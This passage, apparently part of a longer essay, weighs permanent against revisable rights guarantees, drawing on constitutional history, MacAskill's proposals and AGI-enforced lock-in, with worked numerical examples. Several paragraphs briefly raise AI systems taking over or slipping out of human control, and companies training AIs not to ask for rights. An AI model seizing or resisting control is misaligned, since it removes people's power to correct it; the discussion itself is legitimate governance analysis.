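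Suppose a proposal would give 55 people 1 unit of well-being each and cost 45 people 3 units each. A simple majority would pass it, for a total loss of 80, and a two-thirds rule would stop it. The two-thirds rule would also stop a proposal that gave 60 people 3 units each and cost 40 people 1 unit each, which would raise the total by 140. But the second proposal could still pass as an ordinary law, whereas a harmful constitutional rule would be hard to remove. So a demanding standard makes more sense for entrenched rules than for ordinary ones.

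The argument works only if the people whom a rule affects take part in the vote. McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledge that excluding Black Americans and women was a serious defect in the process that produced the American constitution. Future generations and minds that don't exist yet can't take part, and they would make up almost everyone living under a permanent guarantee.

McGinnis and Rappaport also want each generation to be able to amend the constitution by the same kind of large majority that made it. If large majorities produce good rules, a large majority in favour of repeal is evidence that repeal is a good idea. Their reasoning therefore supports rights guarantees that are hard, but not impossible, to revise.

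### When permanence becomes literal

Every entrenched clause so far has depended on people who could die, change their minds or lose a war. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AGI would not need to depend on such people. Error-correcting digital storage would keep its goals from drifting, as the stored copies would in MacAskill's self-enforcing constitution. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

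As with MacAskill's scheme, engineers would first have to learn how to give AGI the goals they intend. Even then, a perfectly preserved text doesn't settle what its words mean in a world its drafters never imagined, so the enforcers might follow every word and still produce results nobody expected. An earlier blog post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could decide the long-run future, and says that no in-depth technical report supported the lock-in claim at the time. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody has tested any of it on a working system.

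It also matters what becomes permanent. *What is lock-in?* includes one definition on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's own definition is narrower and requires a single highest authority with stable values. A floor could be permanent in the first sense while people's values, governments and ways of life kept changing. But enforcing it against everyone might require the kind of authority Riedel describes, and whoever designed that authority could use it for more than enforcing the floor.

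Long time spans also provide the best argument for permanence. Suppose that each century there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody will repeal a revisable guarantee and take permanent control. The chance that this happens at least once is about 63% over 100,000 years, and it is almost certain over a million. A total utilitarian who hopes for a billion good years can't treat that as a small risk. But the argument assumes that the danger stays constant, and a wiser or more dispersed civilisation might reduce it.

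A permanent text also carries a growing risk, because each century brings new circumstances that it may not suit. The choice between permanence and revision depends on how much each kind of failure would destroy. A permanent tyranny might destroy nearly everything, while a badly worded guarantee of food might waste a fraction of one per cent. This suggests making as little permanent as possible, perhaps only a rule that nobody may take away other people's power to revise the floor. Such a rule would guard against the worst kind of repeal and still let people correct the rest. However, it would need enforcers as reliable as those for a fully permanent guarantee, and a mistake in building them would be just as hard to undo.

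### Temporary commitments and early deals

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He thinks this is particularly important for questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, including the rights of AIs and the use of space. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson chose 19 years because he calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at a given time would die within that period.

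Madison replied that people would lose confidence in their rights as the expiry date approached, and that each renewal would set off a struggle over who owned what. This objection is especially strong when applied to a rights floor, because a group that disarms in return for a 20-year guarantee knows that the other side can wait until it expires.

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought them into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. But those countries expected at least as much influence in the second negotiation as in the first. A temporary deal is worth much less to a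 group that expects to have no influence when it is renegotiated.

Rival powers have the most reason to agree on generous terms before anyone knows who will win, and that chance may not come again. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that, in general, delay can mean missing a key window, and that it helps only if a later decision would be better informed or the action would do more good later. MacAskill wants the United States to make credible commitments to share power and benefits after building superintelligence, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

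His two recommendations are compatible, because how early people sign a deal and how long it lasts are separate matters. In the earlier example of the elite and the newcomers, each side valued next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. A 50-year guarantee would then give the elite 99.5% of the value of a permanent one. If the elite valued next year's income at 0.99 of this year's, the guarantee would have to last about 300 years to give them 95%. So a long but temporary guarantee could secure nearly as much peace as a permanent one, at least with people who care mostly about their own lives and their grandchildren's. It would do less for anyone who expected to live for thousands of years, or for a group that wanted its culture to survive indefinitely.

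### Who is on the list

A permanent list of guarantees must permanently settle whom it covers. Norway's drafters in 1814 limited the vote to property holders and civil servants, and banned Jews from the country. Parliament lifted that ban in 1851, gave all adult women the vote in 1913 and ended a similar ban on Jesuits in 1956. Many educated people in 1814 would have seen nothing wrong with the original wording, and modern drafters should expect some of their own exclusions to look as bad to later generations.

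MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a rights guarantee that covers only humans would leave out nearly everyone. He also thinks companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If Chilton and Versteeg are right that rights depend on organised defenders, digital minds will start with a serious disadvantage, and people may not notice for a long time that the guarantee excludes them.

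Past corrections to rights guarantees mostly added people whose capacity to suffer was obvious. With software, drafters could also err by including things that feel nothing. MacAskill warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control of them, though he also thinks that decent treatment would give AIs less reason to take over.

Some guarantees lose more well-being than others when they are extended to beings that aren't conscious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system is conscious. Banning its torture takes 1 unit of well-being from its owner and spares the system 50 if it can suffer, or 5 on average, so the ban is worth having. Guaranteeing it a minimum of resources takes 20 units from other uses and gives the system 100 if it is conscious, or 10 on average, so that guarantee isn't worth having. If research later raised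 the chance to 50%, the average benefit would rise to 50 and the guarantee would be worth having, but a list that nobody could revise would still leave it out.

Even a list that covered only "humans" might become unclear. MacAskill asks whether uploads, digital copies of human minds, should have the same status as human beings or as other digital minds. If a permanent text counted every upload as human, one person could multiply her claims on the guaranteed minimum by copying herself. If it counted none, people who had uploaded themselves to escape a fatal illness might lose all their protections.

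### Between permanent and revisable

One compromise is a floor that people can widen but not narrow. This would have allowed all of Norway's corrections and prevented anyone from reversing them. It suits the ban on torture, where covering something that can't suffer does little harm. It works badly for the minimum of resources, because a new claimant may reduce what the others receive, and it isn't clear whether that counts as widening or narrowing. Mistakes would also accumulate. If legislators widened the floor once a generation and each change had a one in ten chance of being a mistake, there would be about an 88% chance of at least one mistake after twenty generations.

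Drafters could also raise the threshold for amendment over time. For the first ten years a simple majority could fix errors in the wording, and after that it would take two thirds. But people who have just given up power are in the most danger during those first years. It would be safer to make the threshold depend on what the amendment would do. A simple majority could extend a guarantee to new people, and two thirds of two successive parliaments could add an exception. Removing a guarantee could require that same two-thirds vote and the consent of the people it protects.

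However, high amendment thresholds don't always protect the weak. Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires more than three quarters of the legislature to approve an amendment, and the army appoints a quarter of the legislators, so it can block any amendment. Consent rules can also outlast their purpose. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees, so Wyoming's 600,000 people still have as many senators as California's 39 million.

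Fixed review dates force people to reconsider the floor even when nobody powerful wants to. If the floor lapses unless people vote to renew it, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten reviews. If it continues unless people vote to change it, and they do so wrongly 1% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding a bad change over the same ten reviews. So for a floor, a review that leaves the guarantees in force by default is much safer than an expiry date.

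Digital minds complicate the choice of a review date, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours would experience a 19-year wait as 19,000 years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation had been done. But whoever owned the computers could then bring the date forward by running more computation, and a group that wanted to end the guarantee might do so.

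A cap on the share of output that the floor can take makes permanence less risky by limiting how much a mistake can waste. If the floor can never take more than 1% of output, by the earlier break-even test it only has to raise the chance of a good future from 50% to about 50.5%, however badly its drafters misjudged the number of claimants. But the cap also needs a rule about whose share is cut when claims exceed it. Suppose output is a million units, so the cap is 10,000, and 1,000 humans need 1 unit each. The remaining 9,000 units would support about a million digital minds that each needed 1/120 of a unit. If there were 12 million such minds and everyone's share were cut by the same proportion, the humans would get about a tenth of what they needed to survive.

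The floor could pay existing claimants first, in addition to the limits on creating new claimants that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. A cap would not reduce the losses that vetoes cause, so drafters who want parts of the floor to be permanent could keep any veto over other people's use of resources repealable.
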